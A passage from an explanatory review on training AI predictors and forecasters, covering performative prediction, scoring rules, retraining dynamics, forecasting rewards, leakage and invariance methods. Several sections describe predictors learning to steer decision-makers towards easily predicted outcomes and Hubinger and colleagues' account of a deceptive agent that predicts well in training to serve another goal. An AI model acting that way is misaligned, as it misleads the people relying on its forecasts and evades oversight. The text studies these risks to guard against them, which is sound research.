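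| 90% | 95% | Withhold it | 0.09 |

The second predictor gets a better score because death is easier to predict when patients don't receive the care. Its forecast of 95% is false, but the error never shows up in the outcomes because no patient receives the care. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules can't in general elicit correct forecasts, even when each forecast is conditional on an action.

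Hudson proposes making two or more predictors compete. Each one's score is its own loss minus the average loss of the others:

Joint score = own loss − average loss of the other predictors

All the predictors are scored on the same outcome, so making that outcome easier to predict helps them equally and gives none of them an advantage. The decision-maker chooses the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor. If one predictor gives the true 20% chance of a good outcome with extra care and another gives 95%, the doctors provide the care. The false forecast then has an expected loss of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the honest one.

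Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no predictor could score better by changing only its own, the decision-maker takes the best action and all predictors report honestly on that action. Only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes or actions. The main theorems unrealistically assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a predictor could still influence which dish the diner orders.

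Hudson tested the method with small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. To make manipulation easy to learn, the training gradient accounted for how each forecast changed the chosen action. Networks trained on their own loss steered the decision-maker towards actions with predictable outcomes. They became accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained to compete kept improving on all these measures. In one version, the two competing forecasts differed slightly, which is some evidence that the method can tolerate predictors that disagree.

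*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking a predictor what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. A separate program then looks for a forecast that would be accurate if published. For the petrol shortage, the predictor would answer 0.1 + 0.8p for a forecast of p, so the program would publish 0.5. If no forecast would be accurate, the program can choose the one with the smallest gap between the forecast and its result. In the hospital example, that would again be 70%, so the proposal also needs its separate check for harm before publication.

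### What does training on past text select for?

These theorems rank reports by their expected scores, but they don't establish what gradient updates select for or what a trained model aims at. Suppose a model learns from text about past weekends, and petrol stations ran dry on half of them. Reporting a probability of 0.5 that they ran dry has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and reporting 1 has an expected score of 0.5. Lower scores are better, so training favours 0.5. An ability to influence drivers can't lower the loss, because the text describes what drivers have already done.

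What a network computes at one token can help it predict later ones, as in the Othello experiments, but its output probabilities don't affect which tokens come next in a training document.

One writer on AI safety calls this kind of training "postdiction", because the answer exists before the model guesses it. By contrast, someone might predict at 8:00 that a train will be early, see it arrive late at 9:15, and then work out what to change about the prediction. That prediction could have influenced when the train arrived. The same writer argues that the standard way of calculating gradients gives further protection. A model might conceivably lower its recorded loss by corrupting the computer's memory. Training by trial and error would steadily reinforce this trick, but the standard gradient wouldn't, because it describes only the intended calculation.

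Developers often retrain models on newer data, which includes the effects of earlier predictions. If the website first reports 0.7, stations run dry 66% of the time. Retraining then changes the report to 0.66, which lowers the actual chance to 0.628. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap between the report and 0.5, so after 20 rounds the gap is less than a quarter of a percentage point. The report approaches 0.5, even though that is the worst report by expected score, because each round of retraining fits the latest outcomes without accounting for how the new report will change them.

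Oesterheld and colleagues prove that repeated retraining and gradient descent of this kind lead to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions. They get similar results for prediction markets in which no trader has much weight, and for learners whose average performance approaches that of the best alternative when the outcomes are held fixed. If the conditions fail, the reports may never settle. In the hospital example, full retraining would switch between 90% and 20% forever.

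Retraining can also settle on an undesirable forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent forecasts of a run. With their formula for how customers react, retraining leads towards 10% from any forecast below 60%, and towards 90% from any forecast above it. The final forecast is honest either way, but an early error could have caused the bank to fail. A predictor that chose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest expected Brier score would also avoid 60%, but 10% and 90% would tie.

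New data can be misleading if it comes only from people who see the predictions. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study cases like an app whose developers learn from its current users but want to predict everyone's behaviour. In the worst case, users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite of what was predicted. The app would then look more accurate in its users' data while becoming less accurate for the wider population. They prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

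Even if no gradient selects models by their effects on outcomes, people can. Suppose a company tests two forecasters in separate cities and keeps the one with the lower Brier score. One always reports 0.5 and scores 0.25, while the other always reports 0.9 and scores 0.154. The company keeps the second forecaster, which exaggerates but may have had no information about its own influence. Hudson lists this kind of selection, including through competition between firms, among the ways exploitation could arise. Another way on the list is for a model that learned only from historical data to search for high-scoring predictions once it can affect outcomes.

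Hudson's second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Manipulation decreased when the training gradient excluded the networks' influence, as if they were learning only from historical data. Competition between two slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further. The first result is some evidence that fixed data discourages manipulation, but the networks were tiny and had no general knowledge of people that could help them influence someone.

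Bengio and colleagues want training to exclude every signal from the effects of a deployed prediction, so developers could not choose between saved versions of a model by their accuracy after release. A later training run could still use those outcomes as ordinary observations. They point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge its answers. The argument from fixed text therefore applies to base models but not to most assistants.

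### What might a trained predictor be aiming at?

If manipulation can't lower the training loss, training doesn't directly select for it. But a model that would manipulate people after release could have the same training loss as one that wouldn't. Hubinger and colleagues compare five accounts of what a capable text predictor might be. All five could predict the training text well. The last column of the table applies each account to the petrol forecast:

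| What the model might be | How it chooses its output | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| A predictive model of the world | Gives the likeliest next observation from a fixed source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | What that source would probably contain |
| A general inductor | Averages over many hypotheses about the process that produces its data | Depends on which processes it finds likely |
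| An agent minimising its own loss | Minimises its loss on the text it would expect to see in training | The same as in training, if it treats that text as fixed |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | Gives up some accuracy now if this makes later predictions easier | Probably 0 or 1, if the Brier score measures accuracy |
| A deceptive agent | Predicts well in training because this serves another goal | Whatever serves that goal |

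The third row shows that wanting a low loss wouldn't necessarily lead a model to manipulate people. It would matter whether the model had learned to care about its loss on a fixed document or about its score after people had reacted, and training on fixed documents wouldn't distinguish between these two goals. The fourth kind of agent is more worrying because it could benefit from making the whole world easier to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also raises this concern.

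Hubinger and colleagues set aside simpler accounts of what a model might be, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, because they expect those models to predict less well as capabilities grow. Among the remaining accounts, they argue that training is more likely to produce an honest model when the goal is prediction than when it is something like satisfying human preferences. A model that already understands the world needs little extra information to specify the goal of predicting the next token. Human preferences take much more, which gives an advantage to a deceptive model with a simpler goal.

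The prediction goal is more complicated than that, because the model also needs a way to determine which process it is predicting when conditions change, for example if its source no longer exists. A deceptive model might not need to store this, because it could work out whichever answer served its own goal. But it would have to store a way of measuring success at that goal, so it is unclear whether it would be simpler than an honest predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting training data in as simple a way as possible to favor the honest predictor.

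Hubinger and colleagues give two further reasons for optimism. Pretraining doesn't directly reward long-term planning, and a model gains relatively little from understanding its own place in the world, although this can help it predict text about AI. One could add that a model with its own real-world plans would be more complex without predicting any better. But people make plans, and predicting what they write may require much of the machinery needed for planning. Hubinger and colleagues worry that later reinforcement learning could lead the model to use that machinery for plans of its own.

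Like the compression argument, the case for an honest predictor therefore depends largely on what is simple for a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't determine from theory alone how a model turns its understanding of the world into predictions, and will have to examine models' internal workings.

Bengio and colleagues take a different approach and try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They group predictors by training loss and prove that:

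Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous at every level and training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. The paper argues that both quantities should be small if training ignores the effects of predictions, but doesn't measure either for a real model. The argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it gives little assurance against a model that slightly exaggerates a single petrol forecast.

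## Which changes to training would reward accuracy about the world?

Pretraining scores a model's predictions against text that people have already written. Developers could instead score its predictions of events that happen after its training data ends. They could also train it in many environments at once and penalise it for relying on relations that hold in only some of them. Or they could label the data so that the model predicts what people wrote separately from what is true.

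### Turning an event into a reward

To train on events, developers collect questions whose answers the model can't have seen, such as whether a bill will pass by June. The model reads some background, reasons in writing and gives a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program calculates the forecast's Brier score or log loss and flips the sign, so that better forecasts earn higher rewards.

Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 0.7 gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. The training program samples several answers to each question and makes the model more likely to give those with above-average rewards.

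Ordinary text prediction also rewards foresight, but only slightly. In a 1,000-token article about an election, the winner's name might first appear as a single token. A model that gives this token a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 lowers its loss by 0.59 nats, or 0.0006 nats per token of the article. When a model is trained to forecast events, the whole reward depends on who won. Someone also has to check the outcome, usually in a source that the question names. But if that source were the faulty rain gauge, training would still lead to a forecast of 63%.

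The reward is noisy, because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.6. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning.

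In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and 100,000 generated by a program. The model also saw news headlines from before each forecast date. It went through the questions in date order, and only once because repeating them led to severe overfitting. The table gives the results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

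| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market. Several of the researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company that developed the question generator. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, reports that similar training improved a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error.

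### How a proper rule can stop being proper

A strictly proper rule doesn't guarantee that the training algorithm pushes forecasts towards the true probability. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers from each answer's reward and then divides by their standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the subtraction is harmless but the division changes the forecast that training aims for. If the number of sampled answers is large:

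Weight of an outcome in the new target = its true probability / standard deviation of the rewards if it happens

For a yes-or-no event, suppose the sampled forecasts cluster closely around p. Under the Brier rule, the standard deviation is then roughly proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. This gives:

Odds of the new target = true odds × odds of the current forecast

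If the true chance is 0.7 and the model's forecast is already 0.7, the new target has odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 0.84. Once the forecast reaches 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, and it keeps rising towards certainty. A forecast equal to the true chance is therefore stable only when that chance is exactly 0.5.

Turtel and colleagues had seen this happen. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but barely affected how often the outcome the model gave the highest probability was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. They add that with more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

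Questions without a fixed list of answers create another difficulty, because the model has to choose an answer as well as a confidence q that it is right. If the reward were only the Brier score of q, the model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add a point for being correct. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

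Reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right, reporting a confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, which is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and report its actual chance of being right. Log loss would not work here. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if reported with zero confidence. The model would therefore get more reward for a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

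Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Reward | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
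| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks. Adding the Brier term made it much better, but the average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. A separate model trained only to judge confidence did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 and 0.24. Because the answers came from existing datasets, the reward teaches a model to predict how often it will agree with an answer key, even where the key is wrong.

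### From answering to investigating

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 forecasting questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They found that the reward above discouraged models from exploring on hard questions. The formula suggests this is because improving an answer's chance of being correct from 1% to 5% raises p² by only 0.0024, whereas an extra point for correctness would add another 0.04 to the expected reward. They therefore gave accuracy more weight. They reported that the resulting 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025, and that its calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

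Training can also reward a model for finding evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a model that searches a news archive, reads articles and forecasts each event on several dates beforehand. They divide its excess loss into an information gap, from evidence it could have found but didn't, and a reporting gap, from misjudging the evidence it had. The barometer from the first section sorts days into two equal groups, with a 95% and a 45% chance of rain. A forecaster who never looks at it has an information gap of 0.611 − 0.443 = 0.168 nats. If she also reports 0.9 when her evidence supports 0.7, she adds a reporting gap of 0.154 nats.

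After training on 1,028 events, the model's Brier score on 230 later ones improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score covers several possible outcomes and can be as high as 2. Guessing evenly among the options would have scored 0.771, so the questions were still hard for the model. The researchers tested each model, original and trained, on the evidence the other had gathered, and found that both searching and reporting had improved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result with a smaller search agent, whose calibration improved by 30–40% as its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast.

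An important advantage of these systems over text prediction is that they reward a model for predicting what happens rather than what people write about it. If every newspaper expects a bill to pass and it fails, a forecaster whose reward depends on the vote loses by repeating that expectation, even though repeating it would have helped a text predictor with the articles published before the vote.

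### When the answer leaks into the question

Waiting for events is slow, so developers mostly train and test on questions that have already resolved, while trying to hide everything that happened after the forecast date. This is called backtesting. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways for the answer to get through:

- The choice of questions can reveal it. Suppose a test in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only a "no" could have resolved in time. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and 10% in another, had resolved early in a way that gave away the answer.
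- Search engines don't reliably exclude later material. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only with the pandemic.
- A model may know more than its stated cutoff date suggests. GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023, but when told that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting held that month. Paleka and colleagues accept that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in advance.

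Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. It proposes using a separate program to check the date of each claim in the model's reasoning.

Small leaks can affect scores more than the effects researchers are trying to measure. If a tenth of the test questions had leaked answers and a model predicted those answers perfectly, a Brier score of 0.190 would fall to 0.171. That improvement is larger than the difference between o1 and the model that Turtel and colleagues trained. They did take several precautions against leakage in their test set.

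During training, leaks also change what the reward selects for. A model can get more reward by using hints in the question than by weighing evidence, and those hints will be missing when people ask about the real future. When Chandak and colleagues left leaks in their training questions, the model became worse at forecasting. They removed the leaks, used fixed monthly archives of news instead of a search engine, and let the model read only articles from at least a month before each question resolved. The cleanest solution is to use questions that are still open. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents this way, rewarding them with the Brier rule as events happen, and reports that forecasts improved over eight days of training. Live training is slower, and it requires keeping the forecasts from anyone who might act on them and affect the outcomes.

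### How good are the forecasts?

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In the previous Cup, a system from the company Preseen had come third and Metaculus's own bot 33rd of 1,130 (*AI forecasting in 2026*), so the improvement was less sudden than a jump from 33rd to first would imply. De Neufville (2026) mentions Preseen's result in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he has worked with the company. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

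The Cup ran for four months, and its human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Tournaments also reward boldness, unlike proper scoring rules. Suppose many of the questions depend on one 50-50 election. An honest forecaster reports 0.5 on all of them and has a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain has a worse expected score, 0.5, but a 50% chance of a perfect score. With hundreds of entrants, somebody who gambled this way may well finish first. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks.

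Comparisons between teams are less vulnerable to this. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot in summer 2026.

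Results from ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test, support the same conclusion. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting, but the Institute had acknowledged the same limitation and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

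Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), a pseudonymous analysis, questions what these scores measure. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and many forecasters see the market's price before they answer. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that always answering 50% would have scored. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it exactly would have scored 70.9. So a respectable score can come largely from the crowd's judgement, although the best human and AI entries scored 4.7 and 5.7 points above the copying level.

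None of this is strong evidence about rewards based on events, because the leading systems are mostly general-purpose language models with extra tools for finding and combining evidence. The winner of the Cup built his in under 150 hours. Their success is evidence that training on text and the usual later training can produce good forecasts of events beyond the training data. The controlled comparisons by Chandak, Ye, Turtel and their colleagues are better evidence for the reward itself, and they show real but moderate gains.

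### Questions that never resolve

Rewards based on events cover only questions that somebody will settle soon enough to use in training. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes what this leaves out:

- **Conditional forecasts.** If a question asks what would happen under a policy that nobody adopts, it never resolves. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.
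- **Causal forecasts.** A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, so the economy after its victories doesn't reveal the effect of electing it. The Institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.
- **Long-range forecasts.** A question about 2050 can't provide a reward until 2050.

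The post also calls AI progress an anomaly, because top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In most fields, forecasters do well by starting from how often similar things have happened, and rewarding a model on ordinary questions strengthens that habit. It fails when the past is a poor guide, but such cases, like the east-wind days, may be too rare to affect the average reward.

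Training on events therefore extends the loss to outcomes that nobody had written about at the time, but not to matters that nobody will check. The training distribution still doesn't cover the future, so a model trained on the events of 2025 may face unfamiliar conditions in 2027. But training on events can reward habits that carry over, such as looking for evidence and being unsure when there is little of it. The improvements that Damani and Chandak and their colleagues found on unrelated tasks suggest that some of these habits do carry over.

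### Relations that hold everywhere

Another approach uses differences within the training data to find relations that are likely to hold when conditions change. Suppose the data comes from two cities where it rains on half of all days. In both, a less reliable barometer falls before 70% of rainy days and 30% of dry ones. Umbrella use correctly indicates whether a day is rainy on 90% of days in one city and 80% in the other. In a third city, which is missing from the data, people use umbrellas mainly as sunshades, so umbrella use is a correct indicator on only 20% of days.

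| Forecast based on | Log loss in the two training cities | Log loss in the third city |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 0.423 | 1.550 |
| Barometer | 0.611 | 0.611 |

Ordinary training on the combined data favours umbrellas. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features that support the same forecast in every training environment. The condition, as Huh and Baidya (2022) state it in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, is that the average outcome for any given value of the features must be the same in all environments. The barometer meets this condition, since a falling barometer means a 0.7 chance of rain in both cities, but umbrellas do not, because the chance of rain when people carry them is 0.9 in one city and 0.8 in the other.

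A network can't easily search every possible set of features to check this condition, so the practical version adds a penalty to the loss. To compute the penalty, it multiplies the network's raw output by a number, w, set to 1, and measures the slope of the loss with respect to w in each environment. If the forecasts are right in every environment, every slope is zero. But each slope is an average over a whole environment, so it can also be zero when forecasts are too confident in some situations and not confident enough in others.

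Theoretical studies have found serious weaknesses in invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version can miss the intended relation even in very simple problems based on the original examples, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The paper also finds that the method is extremely sensitive to chance variation in the sample. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a classifier can come extremely close to satisfying the method's objective while relying on unstable features for most test cases. Such a classifier does worse than chance in environments that differ enough from the training ones.

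Huh and Baidya trace the failures to the condition itself and propose reversing it, so that for a given outcome, the average value of the features must be the same in every environment. In a drier city where it rains on only 20% of days, a falling barometer means a 37% chance of rain instead of 70%, so the original condition would rule out the barometer. The reversed condition would allow it, because the barometer still falls before 70% of rainy days. Huh and Baidya prove that their method finds stable predictors in linear problems, given enough environments, and report near-optimal results on image tasks. A forecaster using the method in a new city would still need to know how often it rains there.

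All of these methods depend on how the training environments differ. If umbrellas had matched the weather on 90% of days in both cities, they would have passed the test, even after adding a thousand more cities with the same habits. Adding one city where people used umbrellas as sunshades would have made them fail. The theorem by Richens and Everitt is a stricter version of the same point, since it derives causal knowledge from success under every local intervention, not just many.

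This also explains why a larger dataset isn't necessarily more useful. D'Amour and colleagues found that models pretrained on far more images still behaved differently from one another on altered photographs, despite similar test scores. By contrast, Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates per event consistently beat training on one. Each date gives the model different evidence about the same outcome, which makes it harder to rely on a rule that works only at one stage of a story. But extra dates also mean more training examples, so the benefit may not come from variety alone.

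Training across environments does little about errors in the record. If every city's gauge misses one wet day in ten, a falling barometer in any city means a 63% chance of recorded rain. The method will keep that relation because it is stable across cities. Only a city with a better gauge could reveal the problem, and the method would show only that the records disagree. Somebody would still have to decide which gauge is right.

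### Separating claims from facts

The remaining proposal changes what the model has to predict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, outlines a system called Scientist AI, designed to explain observations instead of imitating or pleasing people. One component would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Both are meant to represent uncertainty.

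Such a system treats a sentence on a web page as an observation that somebody wrote it, and has to use its theories to judge whether the sentence is true. In the earlier example, 60% of forum posts about cracking your knuckles repeated a myth. A model trained on labelled data should still give a probability of 0.60 that the next forum post will make that claim, but it would have a separate output for the probability that the claim is true, which could be close to zero. An ordinary language model has no output reserved for that second probability, even if it has computed it internally.

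Labelled facts can also settle questions that claims alone leave open. In the three-source example, the pattern of agreement fitted two accounts equally well, one where source 1 is right 90% of the time and one where it is wrong 90% of the time. A single verified answer that matches source 1 favours the first account by 9 to 1, and three such answers favour it by 729 to 1. The model could then use what it has learned about each source's reliability on thousands of questions whose answers nobody has verified.

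Weighing theories also helps when the data don't show which one is right. Suppose a system gives equal weight to the theory that umbrellas cause rain, which predicts a 90% chance of rain if a city hands them out, and to the theory that they don't, which predicts 60%. It should report 75%. If the second theory is true, this forecast has an excess loss of 0.05 nats, compared with 0.31 for a network whose inductive bias led it to settle on the first. But this improvement depends on the system having thought of the right theory and given it a fair weight, and the training loss doesn't measure either for interventions that never appear in the data.

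The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI but doesn't report training one. Bengio and colleagues' later bound on dangerous predictors is a theorem, not an experimental result. Some of the experiments on false documents are relevant, though they had other purposes. Sutradhar and Roger's work with tagged facts suggests that a network can learn what a label of this kind means. But warning notices had little effect in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that a network may learn this only if the training data makes the label useful for prediction.

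### Who decides what is a fact?

Most of Sutradhar and Roger's tagged statements were false, but their model relied on them anyway. Labels mark which statements a model should treat as true, but the model has to learn what "true" means from those same labels. If the people or programs that assign the labels make consistent mistakes, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting the probability that they would label a statement a fact. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the same problem for its reporter, which could answer with the truth or with what its human trainers would believe.

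Developers can reduce such mistakes by labelling only statements they can verify, such as proved theorems, direct measurements and the results of well-run experiments. But then the labels cover only questions that are easy to check, and sources may be less reliable on the others. Suppose a group of experts is right about 99% of the questions that developers can verify and 60% of those they can't. A model that learns the experts' reliability from the labels will give their unverified claims a probability of 0.99. Its excess loss on those claims is:

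0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) = 1.18 nats

That loss is larger than the 0.02 nats the model would lose by answering 50% every time. It never appears in the training loss because those claims have no labels. A careful model might allow for hard questions being different. How much it should allow for this depends on its prior assumptions, because the labelled data contains no evidence about it.

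Resolved forecasts could supply some of the missing evidence. For example, nobody can verify what experts say about a drug until its trial reports. A developer could record such claims before the results arrive, label them afterwards, and measure how reliable the experts were on questions that were hard at the time. This would correct much of the overconfidence in the example, as long as the questions that eventually resolve resemble the ones that never do. Nobody can check that resemblance for questions about the causes of a past war or the effects of a policy that no government has tried.
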